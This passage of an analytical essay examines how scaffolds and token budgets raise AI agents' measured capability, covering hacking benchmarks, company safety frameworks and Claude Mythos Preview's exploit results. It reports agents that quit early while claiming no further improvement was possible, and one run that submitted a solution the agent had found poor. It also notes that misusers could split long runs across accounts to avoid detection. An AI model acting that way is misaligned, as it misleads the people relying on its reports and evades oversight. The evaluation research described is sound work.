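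Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. A program draws tasks at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new set of the same size. Some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The program calculates both time horizons on the new set, records which scaffold came out ahead, and repeats the process many times. A result of 50.7% is about what a coin toss would give. A result of 14.5% means that Triframe was ahead in about 85% of the samples, which favours METR's scaffold but falls short of the 95% or more that researchers usually want before they call a difference real.

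These percentages don't show how large the difference was. A figure near 50% can mean that two scaffolds perform alike or that the data are too noisy to tell them apart. Still, a scaffold that doubled or tripled a model's time horizon would probably have won far more often. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with three other models.

The researcher considered whether the test was unfair to the commercial products. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code was still gaining slightly as it approached its budget of 8 million tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed its time horizon. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specially for Codex might have done better, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the result. The most serious limitation is that the agents worked alone, whereas people normally use these products interactively and check the work as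 it proceeds. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present to reply. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Large gaps between good and bad scaffolds

Other work suggests that scaffolds matter less for coding than they once did. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores on a widely used coding benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that gap may reflect differences between the two models. A minimal scaffold reached 76.8%.

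Training probably explains some of the narrowing gap between scores in different scaffolds, though scores near the top of a test also have less room to spread out. Early models were weak at planning, calling tools and recovering from errors, so scaffolds had to compensate. Developers now train models to do these things themselves. They also have a commercial reason to make a model work in whatever software a customer uses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes tests of the same model in several scaffolds and calls its performance robust across them.

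The largest of these comparisons is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), where three open-weight models each attempted 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Since the variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, a scaffold typically moved the success rate by less than 3 percentage points from the average (√(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027). The same calculation gives up to 8 points for the choice of model. One model, Inkling, was an exception, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

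In some other results, the choice of scaffold appears to make an enormous difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and a smaller OpenAI model lost nearly 48 points.

The lower scores, however, came from a general-purpose scaffold and the higher ones from SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software engineering. The gap shows how much a tester can underestimate a model by using an unsuitable scaffold, but it doesn't show that someone could suddenly add another 34 points to the better score. The small-steps premise depends on how much a new scaffold improves on the best one defenders already know about, and most published improvements of that kind are much smaller.

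Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, is useful for comparing scaffolds because several teams compete on it. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes software that searches for better scaffolds automatically. With Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, it reached 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next-best published agent. Another automatic method, in *MemoHarness* (2026), reached 80.6% on a version of the test, 8.4 points above Codex and with about 30% fewer failures. Some of the comparisons in *MemoHarness* involve whole commercial products, so the scaffold may not be responsible for the entire difference.

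With the larger Opus 4.6, the scaffold from *Meta-Harness* scored 76.4%, second among agents using that model. The leader reported 81.8%, but the *Meta-Harness* researchers could not reproduce this from its public code and concluded that it seemed to depend on unpublished components. The gap was only about 5 points, but if they were right, the best scaffold for a publicly available model was partly private, which counts against the premise that gains appear in public first.

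### Agents that stop too early

Companies that sell coding agents give them constant attention. In June 2026, researchers at Fulcrum tested agents on a task that gets much less attention and roughly doubled their scores with fairly simple changes.

The agent, running on Opus 4.6, had to write instructions for a smaller model that composes poems. A judge scored the poems by preferences that the agent could not see. The agent could request a limited number of scores, use them to infer these preferences, and revise its instructions. This resembles many practical problems in which someone repeatedly adjusts a design and measures the result. The researchers used five judges and limits of up to 10,000 scores.

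The researchers' most effective prompt mainly gave the agent a reason to continue. In it, they told the agent that the judge's preferences were learnable, that near-perfect scores were possible, and that a score of about 4 was far from the best. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, adding only this information raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' adjusted scale. With their fuller prompt, Opus 4.6 made better use of each score but did not request more of them.

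Getting agents to use a larger budget was harder. By default, they used a smaller share of it as it grew. One scaffold intercepted each submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs at the largest budget, the agent replied that it had run out of useful ideas or reached its limit, and on average the runs left more than half of the budget unused. Another scaffold did not let the agent finish until it had used 95% of its budget. Agents then used the rest by scoring instructions they had already tried.

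Restarting the agent worked much better. When an agent submitted its answer, the software shut it down and started a new one with the old agent's files and a summary of its work. Frequently shortening the record of past steps helped in a similar way. At a budget of 1,000 scores, these methods used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the improved prompt alone, so part of the gain came from more test-time compute. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied test-time compute separately.

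A doubling on this scale doesn't mean that twice as many tasks were solved, and a scaffold that improves instructions for writing poems might do little for a dangerous skill. The prompt also said that a near-perfect answer existed, which the researchers knew to be true but a person working on an unsolved problem would not. That person could still include the same reassurance, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would help if it were false.

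Even so, the result is awkward for testers, because an agent that stops early and reports that no improvement is possible looks just like one that has reached its limit. A user could discover the difference with a paragraph of text and a few lines of software. The same researchers also tried a manager agent that divided work among other agents, and a long prompt urging the agent to really try, but neither helped. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which changes would produce the large improvement.

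### The argument over a hidden overhang

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at Conjecture, argued in 2025 that companies move on to the next model before they have properly explored the last one, so each new model arrives with many undiscovered capabilities. Safety frameworks assume that a test will show when a model reaches a threshold, but a model with undiscovered capabilities may already be well past the threshold by then. Alfour thought people made this worse by assuming there were no undiscovered capabilities when they didn't know how many there were.

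One commenter replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already drawn out most of the easily reached capabilities. The commenter added that performance on the tasks developers train for gives testers a rough limit on what better elicitation could achieve. If a model does well on programming problems with checkable answers but badly on messier work, a cautious tester can assume that better elicitation would bring the messy work up to the same level. The commenter thought that spending as much as human wages, or well above them, on test-time compute might bring capabilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but that the cost would make this somewhat impractical.

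Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others. His main point was that people consistently underestimate it. He said that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought massive returns. He added that today's tests would be reliable only if today's testers were better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

Another commenter asked Alfour for a concrete task that current models failed at but could complete if they were elicited better. Alfour listed methods, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, but no task. He argued that people would know far more about using these models in three years, as they had learned a lot in the previous three, and that someone's inability to think of an example now was weak evidence that none existed. The commenter replied that in their experience models failed because they reasoned too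 shallowly, and that the best prompts often worked only because a person had put a lot of task-specific knowledge into them.

A better test, suggested by someone else, is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones when given the best possible elicitation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives coding scores that partly answer this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 53.6% in its best scaffold, while Opus 4 scored 73.2% in a fairly ordinary one. Scaffolds raised the older model's score by about 20 points, and Opus 4 scored about 20 points higher still. The comparison would be stronger if someone had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2026 scaffolds.

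The sharpest disagreement was over Alfour's claim that coding agents such as Claude Code owed their advantage mainly to their scaffolds. A commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a coding test with only a command line, against 74% with more elaborate software, and cited METR's 2024 experiment. Alfour objected that building coding agents was not METR's business. METR's February 2026 comparison tested the commercial products directly and found no clear advantage, at least when they worked alone, so the evidence on coding is now against Alfour's claim.

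His argument is stronger where nobody has seriously tried to get more out of the models. The commenter who defended the shrinking overhang conceded that a decent amount of effort could plausibly make models much more useful for biological weapons, and that open-weight models were therefore more dangerous than they seemed. Another participant doubted that scaffolds would add much more, but took an overhang in training methods more seriously because reasoning models had already revealed one.

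The matter is also hard to settle by experiment. Another writer asked whether current models could automate 95% of AI research tasks if a strong team spent four years on elicitation with a tenth of the original training compute. Most people would say no, but nobody can check, because a better model always arrives first. The writer thought researchers last fully explored a model around 2018, when thousands of them spent years working with the BERT family of models. A critic replied that extrapolating from trends would still give a fairly good estimate.

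The lead of 6 to 12 months can help either defenders or attackers. A safety tester who spends heavily might see a dangerous capability up to a year before ordinary users could afford it, which is longer than many countermeasures would need. A wealthy attacker who privately spends the same amount gets the capability equally early.

### Where steps are likely to be small

The small-steps premise has the strongest support in programming and command-line work, where software can check the answer, developers train their models heavily and many people compete to build the best agent. Once such a task has a competent scaffold, a better one has usually added 0 to about 8 points. This fits Christiano's view that steady effort uses up the easy gains.

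Average scores can still hide a new ability on a particular task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, so a tester who watches only the average will miss a newly solved task that is dangerous. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives one reason for this change. In tests that asked agents to reproduce published research from its code, the scaffold influenced how a model made repairs. Agents using Codex fixed the existing code directly 82% of the time, while those using the CORE-Agent scaffold did so 49% of the time and otherwise tended to write a replacement. On problems where agents had tried both approaches, direct fixes succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%.

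The premise is weaker for work that involves other people or has no clear endpoint. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small customer-service test in which changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, or four of the 15 tasks. ReAct scored lowest with all three models, although METR's version of it had performed about as well as Claude Code. After letting Claude run a small shop, Anthropic attributed many of Claude's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding. One participant in the overhang dispute guessed that people had put at most a tenth as much work into scaffolds for such experiments as into Claude Code. Where few people have tried to build a good scaffold, the first serious attempt may produce many small gains at once.

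Dangerous skills other than hacking often fall into this neglected group. There is little evidence about them because nearly all the measurements above concern harmless tasks.

Automatic search could also shorten the time between steps. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a program that reads the records of an agent's failed attempts and rewrites the agent's scaffold. After 31 task runs, it raised the success rate from 52.6% to 73.7% on the same Terminal-Bench tasks it was using to tune the scaffold. The reported scores are all consistent with a set of 19 tasks, so the gain was probably four tasks. A method that needs so few runs would let an attacker make quick progress on any goal that software can score. It would also let a developer run the same search on its dangerous-capability tests before release, instead of waiting for users to find a better scaffold.

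## Token budgets: capability that can be bought without a new technique

A user can get a larger token budget just by paying for it, whereas someone has to design a better scaffold. The model and the scaffold stay the same, and the agent works for longer. If the larger budget alone takes a model past a danger threshold, there is no new method for anyone to publish or notice. During 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much a larger budget increases capability.

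### Longer runs in hacking tests

Testers cap an agent's tokens, steps or running time to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025 the caps seemed harmless, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, describes a change that began with the models of November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

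AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added compaction, in which software condenses the older part of the record to make room. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

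The average run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns instead. Most of its attempts cost between $1 and $20, and a few of the hardest cost close to $100.

Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Later gains therefore cost more, because going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds no more than going from 1 million to 2 million. But the initial budget costs so little that a user can afford several doublings. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or roughly 5 points per doubling. AISI had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and it could not determine how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model.

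Those tasks were narrow exercises, such as finding and exploiting one weakness, whereas a real intrusion needs many steps in a row. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

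Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special technical skill to do this. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of the corporate attack and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would bring the average to nearly 16. The best single run completed 22 steps. The models did far worse on the industrial system, where the newest averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the agents started with access to them, so the same agents would achieve less against a well-run company.

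### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plot success against tokens used, which AISI calls a capability curve. Suppose a tester makes N attempts at a set of tasks, and attempt i first reaches a correct answer after κᵢ tokens. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is the share of attempts that have succeeded by then:

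S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

An ordinary test score is one point on a curve of performance against token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can get the scores for smaller budgets from one long run, because it records when each success came.

A longer task usually has more steps, and the agent uses tokens on each one to read, reason, act and check the result. To measure the relationship, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, combines 211 software tasks from METR with 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. For each task, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly

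tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. As a rule of thumb, AISI puts the cost at thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures climb faster than the fitted α would allow, so they are only a rough guide.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and the tester allows 2.5 million tokens per task. The agent gets a full attempt at one-hour and two-hour tasks but fails every task of three hours or more, however skilled it is. The results look the same as if the model couldn't do tasks longer than two and a half hours. Something similar happened with the 32-step corporate attack, which no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

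When testers give every model the same small token budget, they underestimate the newest ones the most. Newer models solved harder tasks than their predecessors in all six task sets that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, and in five of the six they succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could do. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

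### What a larger budget is worth in months

AISI's figures allow a rough conversion from tokens to time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's mid-2026 study found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. That gives

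log₂(14 / 2) ≈ 2.8 doublings

2.8 × 4.7 months ≈ 13 months

A user who pays for 50 million tokens today gets about the time horizon that a tester with 2.5 million would expect to first see in models released 13 months later. The user's budget is 20 times the tester's, or 4.3 doublings, so each doubling was equivalent to about three months of model progress.

The calculation is exact, but it uses uncertain figures. The 14 hours is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Before the mid-2026 study, AISI had written that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its estimate for the corporate attack went from 14 hours in one publication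 to about 20 in another.

The estimate depends even more on the doubling time. Leaving out any single model moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would make the larger budget equal to 11.5 to 14 months of progress. AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months would make it equal to 22 months. The doubling time could also be shorter than 4.7 months, since the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, beat that trend. AISI also found that recent progress looks about 60% steeper when every model gets 50 million tokens. If that means a doubling time of 2.9 months, the larger budget would equal about eight months of progress.

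The larger budget probably lengthened the horizon by about as much as a year of model development would, but the user does not get the other improvements a new model would bring. Next year's model would presumably do short tasks more cheaply, and it could also use a large budget.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

Hacking may benefit more from long runs than other tasks do. McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of tasks in other fields. They used a simple scaffold with compaction and let the model submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain from increasing the token budget above the level that published tests typically use. Where that level varies, the comparison starts from the top of the range.

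| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

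Testers in programming already use large token budgets, so the small gains there are less reassuring than they look. On the same two programming tests, AISI found that performance was about 25% higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million. The gain in mathematics is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the models differed widely.

HealthBench is the clearest counterexample, because its scores barely moved when the token budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI explains that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A model that writes medical advice can't check it this way. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores still rose by about 14 points when models could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best,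 but a real user would have to know which answer was best.

The same difficulty affects the expert-knowledge questions, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out whether the attack worked, but someone planning a biological weapon mostly can't find out whether the plan would work without a laboratory. Larger budgets may therefore affect biological weapons planning more as they affect medical advice than as they affect hacking. None of these studies tested this.

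Larger token budgets do not always help much. In METR's February 2026 comparison of scaffolds, quadrupling the budget barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon, and AISI acknowledged that, given METR's findings, its own may not hold for all software work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten models, reports that performance plateaus as runs get longer. Running many attempts in parallel helped less than it could have, because models often produced a correct answer but did not select it. However, the study left out methods that compress the record of past steps. AISI used one, which could explain much of the disagreement, because without compression that record fills the model's context window during a long run.

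*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a result between these. Four agent systems worked on four sets of tasks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four improved across the whole range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before.

The researchers compared this with the simplest way to use tokens, which is to restart many times and keep the best result. The best of ten fresh attempts beats a single attempt with odds of ten to one. In chess's Elo rating system, those odds correspond to 400 points, so every tenfold increase in restarts adds another 400. Once an agent's gains from continuing fall below that rate, the user gets better results by restarting it, provided they can tell which result is best.

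### Buying capability in private

AISI's curves fit the small-steps premise in that each doubling of the token budget adds a modest and fairly predictable amount of capability, with no abrupt change. But a user can make several doublings at once. Someone can raise the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens in an afternoon and skip about a year of the progress that the low-budget tests were measuring. That user sees a sudden jump in capability that is invisible to the public.

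Money is not much of a barrier for hacking tasks of this length. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a run costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, each success costs $200. AISI and Irregular found that this figure first falls as the token budget grows, because more runs succeed, and later rises, because the agent has already made a fatal mistake in a growing share of the runs still going. An attacker could find the budget with the lowest cost per success by experiment, as a tester would.

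Using tokens leaves traces on the company's servers, so Roger's argument about catching people who misuse closed models applies even if the attacker tries no new methods. The company has more chances to notice a longer attack. If each million tokens independently had a 1% chance of drawing attention, the company would detect a run of 2.5 million tokens about 2.5% of the time and a run of 50 million about 39% of the time.

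Volume alone is a poor signal, however, because honest customers run long jobs too. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild an existing program from scratch, so an attacker's 50 million tokens would not stand out. The company would have to recognise what the agent was doing, but the attacker could split the work between several accounts or companies.

Testers can also pay for larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues used a set of 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, that comes to about $3,550 per model, a small expense for a company that trains one. Testers can also see that performance is still rising at the spending cap, so they know, before any customer spends more, that a larger budget would improve it further. This warning signal is unusually convenient because it can be measured before release and doesn't depend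 on outsiders discovering anything.

Testing costs rise quickly for longer tasks. The most expensive 50-million-token run cost AISI just under $60. At that price, an attempt with 1 billion tokens would cost up to $1,200, and 355 such attempts would cost more than $400,000. An attacker needs only one target, while a tester has to cover every kind of attack and repeat each attempt to get a reliable estimate. AISI is trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks.

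As tokens become cheaper, ordinary criminals will be able to afford these budgets. As with other expensive elicitation, a tester who spends the money early gains time before criminals can do the same, but gains no time on a state that spends as much on the day of release.

### What developers promise about later gains

A developer can prepare for later gains by keeping a safety margin and by retesting released models. Anthropic's first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, called for new tests at least every three months and a 6× buffer between a tested model and a danger threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms.

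Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because its techniques did not let it predict confidently how far a model was from a threshold. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how later scaling and research would affect the results. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it judged that the shorter schedule had led to rushed testing.

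At the same time, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on a page it still updates that it had not fully kept to the original rules. One round of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the 6× buffer. Although Anthropic was trying to follow its own rules, some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, including choosing the best of several answers and step-by-step prompting. Step-by-step prompting was one of the best-known methods in the field, and Wei and colleagues had published their measurements of it more than two years earlier. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for reporting them.

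The old buffer might not have been large enough to cover token budgets. To explain what a doubling of progress means, Anthropic's current policy uses a hypothetical year in which effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, 13 months of progress would be about an elevenfold increase, nearly twice the old buffer. This comparison combines a hypothetical growth rate with AISI's hacking trend, so it shows only that an easy change in settings can use up a seemingly generous margin.

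The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and contains neither the buffer nor the six-month rule for new tests. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results, safeguards and an overall judgment of risk for every model then in public use. This gives the company a useful, regular occasion to re-examine older models, but the policy does not require the test results to be new or set a minimum token budget. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A customer's discovery about an existing model does not trigger this analysis.

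Anthropic has also changed the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, recounts that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone.

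OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to stating the problem. Under it, OpenAI tests models with the best available scaffolds and the most capable settings, and treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI also promises to watch for better elicitation methods and reassess its tests "as needed". The framework also applies when OpenAI changes how it offers an existing model, for example by allowing fine-tuning. But when a customer builds a better scaffold or pays for a longer run, nothing changes on OpenAI's side, so reassessment would depend on someone at the company noticing.

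A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law, adds a timetable. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules. The first exception is circular unless somebody has retested the model, because testing is how OpenAI would find a change. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests if it has reason to think a model's risks have changed, and it monitors use after launch with automated detection and human review. It also promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure. Its example is a decision to treat a model as having crossed a threshold because tests could not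 rule it out. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it leaves the size of the margin to judgment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, has the most explicit margin. The company sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each danger threshold, so that a model should reach the alert threshold before it could become dangerous between two assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. The framework doesn't specify the size of the margin, and it mainly ties new assessments to new versions of a model. Staff check for a material change after further training, so they would miss a gain that came only from a larger token budget.

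Google DeepMind says that it tries to test with suitable scaffolds and test-time compute, and that its risk assessments can take later improvements into account. It also concedes that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than its own testers do, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. AISI's results suggest that, to be conservative enough, a tester who caps a hacking test at 2.5 million tokens would have to treat a 2-hour horizon as if it were 14 hours.

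The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to requiring some of these practices. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories commit to test with state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant misusers could achieve. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must also run lighter tests at suitable trigger points and keep monitoring a model once it is on the market.

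Matching misusers is the right standard for token budgets, if companies apply it to rich misusers as well as poor ones. Monitoring also matters, because a company can see from its own records what its customers' longest runs achieve. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A six-month interval would still be slow, because it is longer than the 120 days before serious harm in the favourable invented case, even without counting the time needed to develop a countermeasure.

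Written commitments across the industry are more limited. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with such policies, of which nine address how often they test and seven address elicitation. The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers wanted thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and wanted companies to keep checking their safeguards after release, because better scaffolds can make a safeguard inadequate even if the model has not changed.

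The median score was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, which covers margins, and 21% for treating risk, which covers monitoring. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that others already use. The reviewers graded written commitments rather than what companies do, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

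## Claude Mythos Preview: a sudden jump or a capability already within reach

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public because it considered the model too good at breaking into software. Critics replied that older and far cheaper models could already do much of what Anthropic described. If they were right, the capability was an overhang in models that anyone could use. If Anthropic was right, the capability appeared in one step inside a company, and the optimist's argument does not cover it, because that argument is about gains after release, when a better scaffold or a larger token budget improves a model that people already have.

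The dispute concerns two skills, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can usually repair a flaw without building an exploit for it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

### From internal use to general release

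Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, the first time it had run such a check. In later tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask it for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning.

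Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after it began using the model internally. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require these restrictions, so a competitor following an identical policy could have sold the model to everyone on the first day.

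On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. On June 9 it released a successor in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another access program into three tiers.

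### A large gain in building exploits

The best evidence of a jump comes from two tests that Anthropic had already run on its previous model, Opus 4.6, and repeated on Mythos Preview. In one, Mythos Preview tried to build exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla had since fixed. The other started from about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-step scale, where the top grade meant complete control over what the program did next. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both. The table adds the average result from AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

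| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source targets fully controlled | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in AISI's attack | 16 | 22 |

Opus 4.6 exploited the Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. If Mythos Preview had about as many attempts, Opus 4.6 needed roughly 90 times as many per success. Software can check whether an exploit works, so a user could have kept trying Opus 4.6 until one did. The increase in capability between the two models was enormous, though the two earlier successes could be seen as an early, weak sign of it. In March, the month before Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic told the public that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff were already using its successor.

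AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides a check from outside the company. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

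In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing partners had been using this stronger version since April 7, and that AISI's first results came from an earlier one. The model therefore already had these capabilities at launch, although Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that it appeared to have gained them since. For about five weeks, AISI's published results understated what the partners' version could do.

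Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, but they used the early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

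The interval runs from three months ahead of trend, which is a good model release, to 13 months, which is a year's progress in one step. Even 13 months is no larger than the gain that a bigger token budget appears to produce in AISI's hacking tests, although that estimate uses a different measure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI was unsure whether the recent results marked a faster trend or a single jump.

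### What older models could already find

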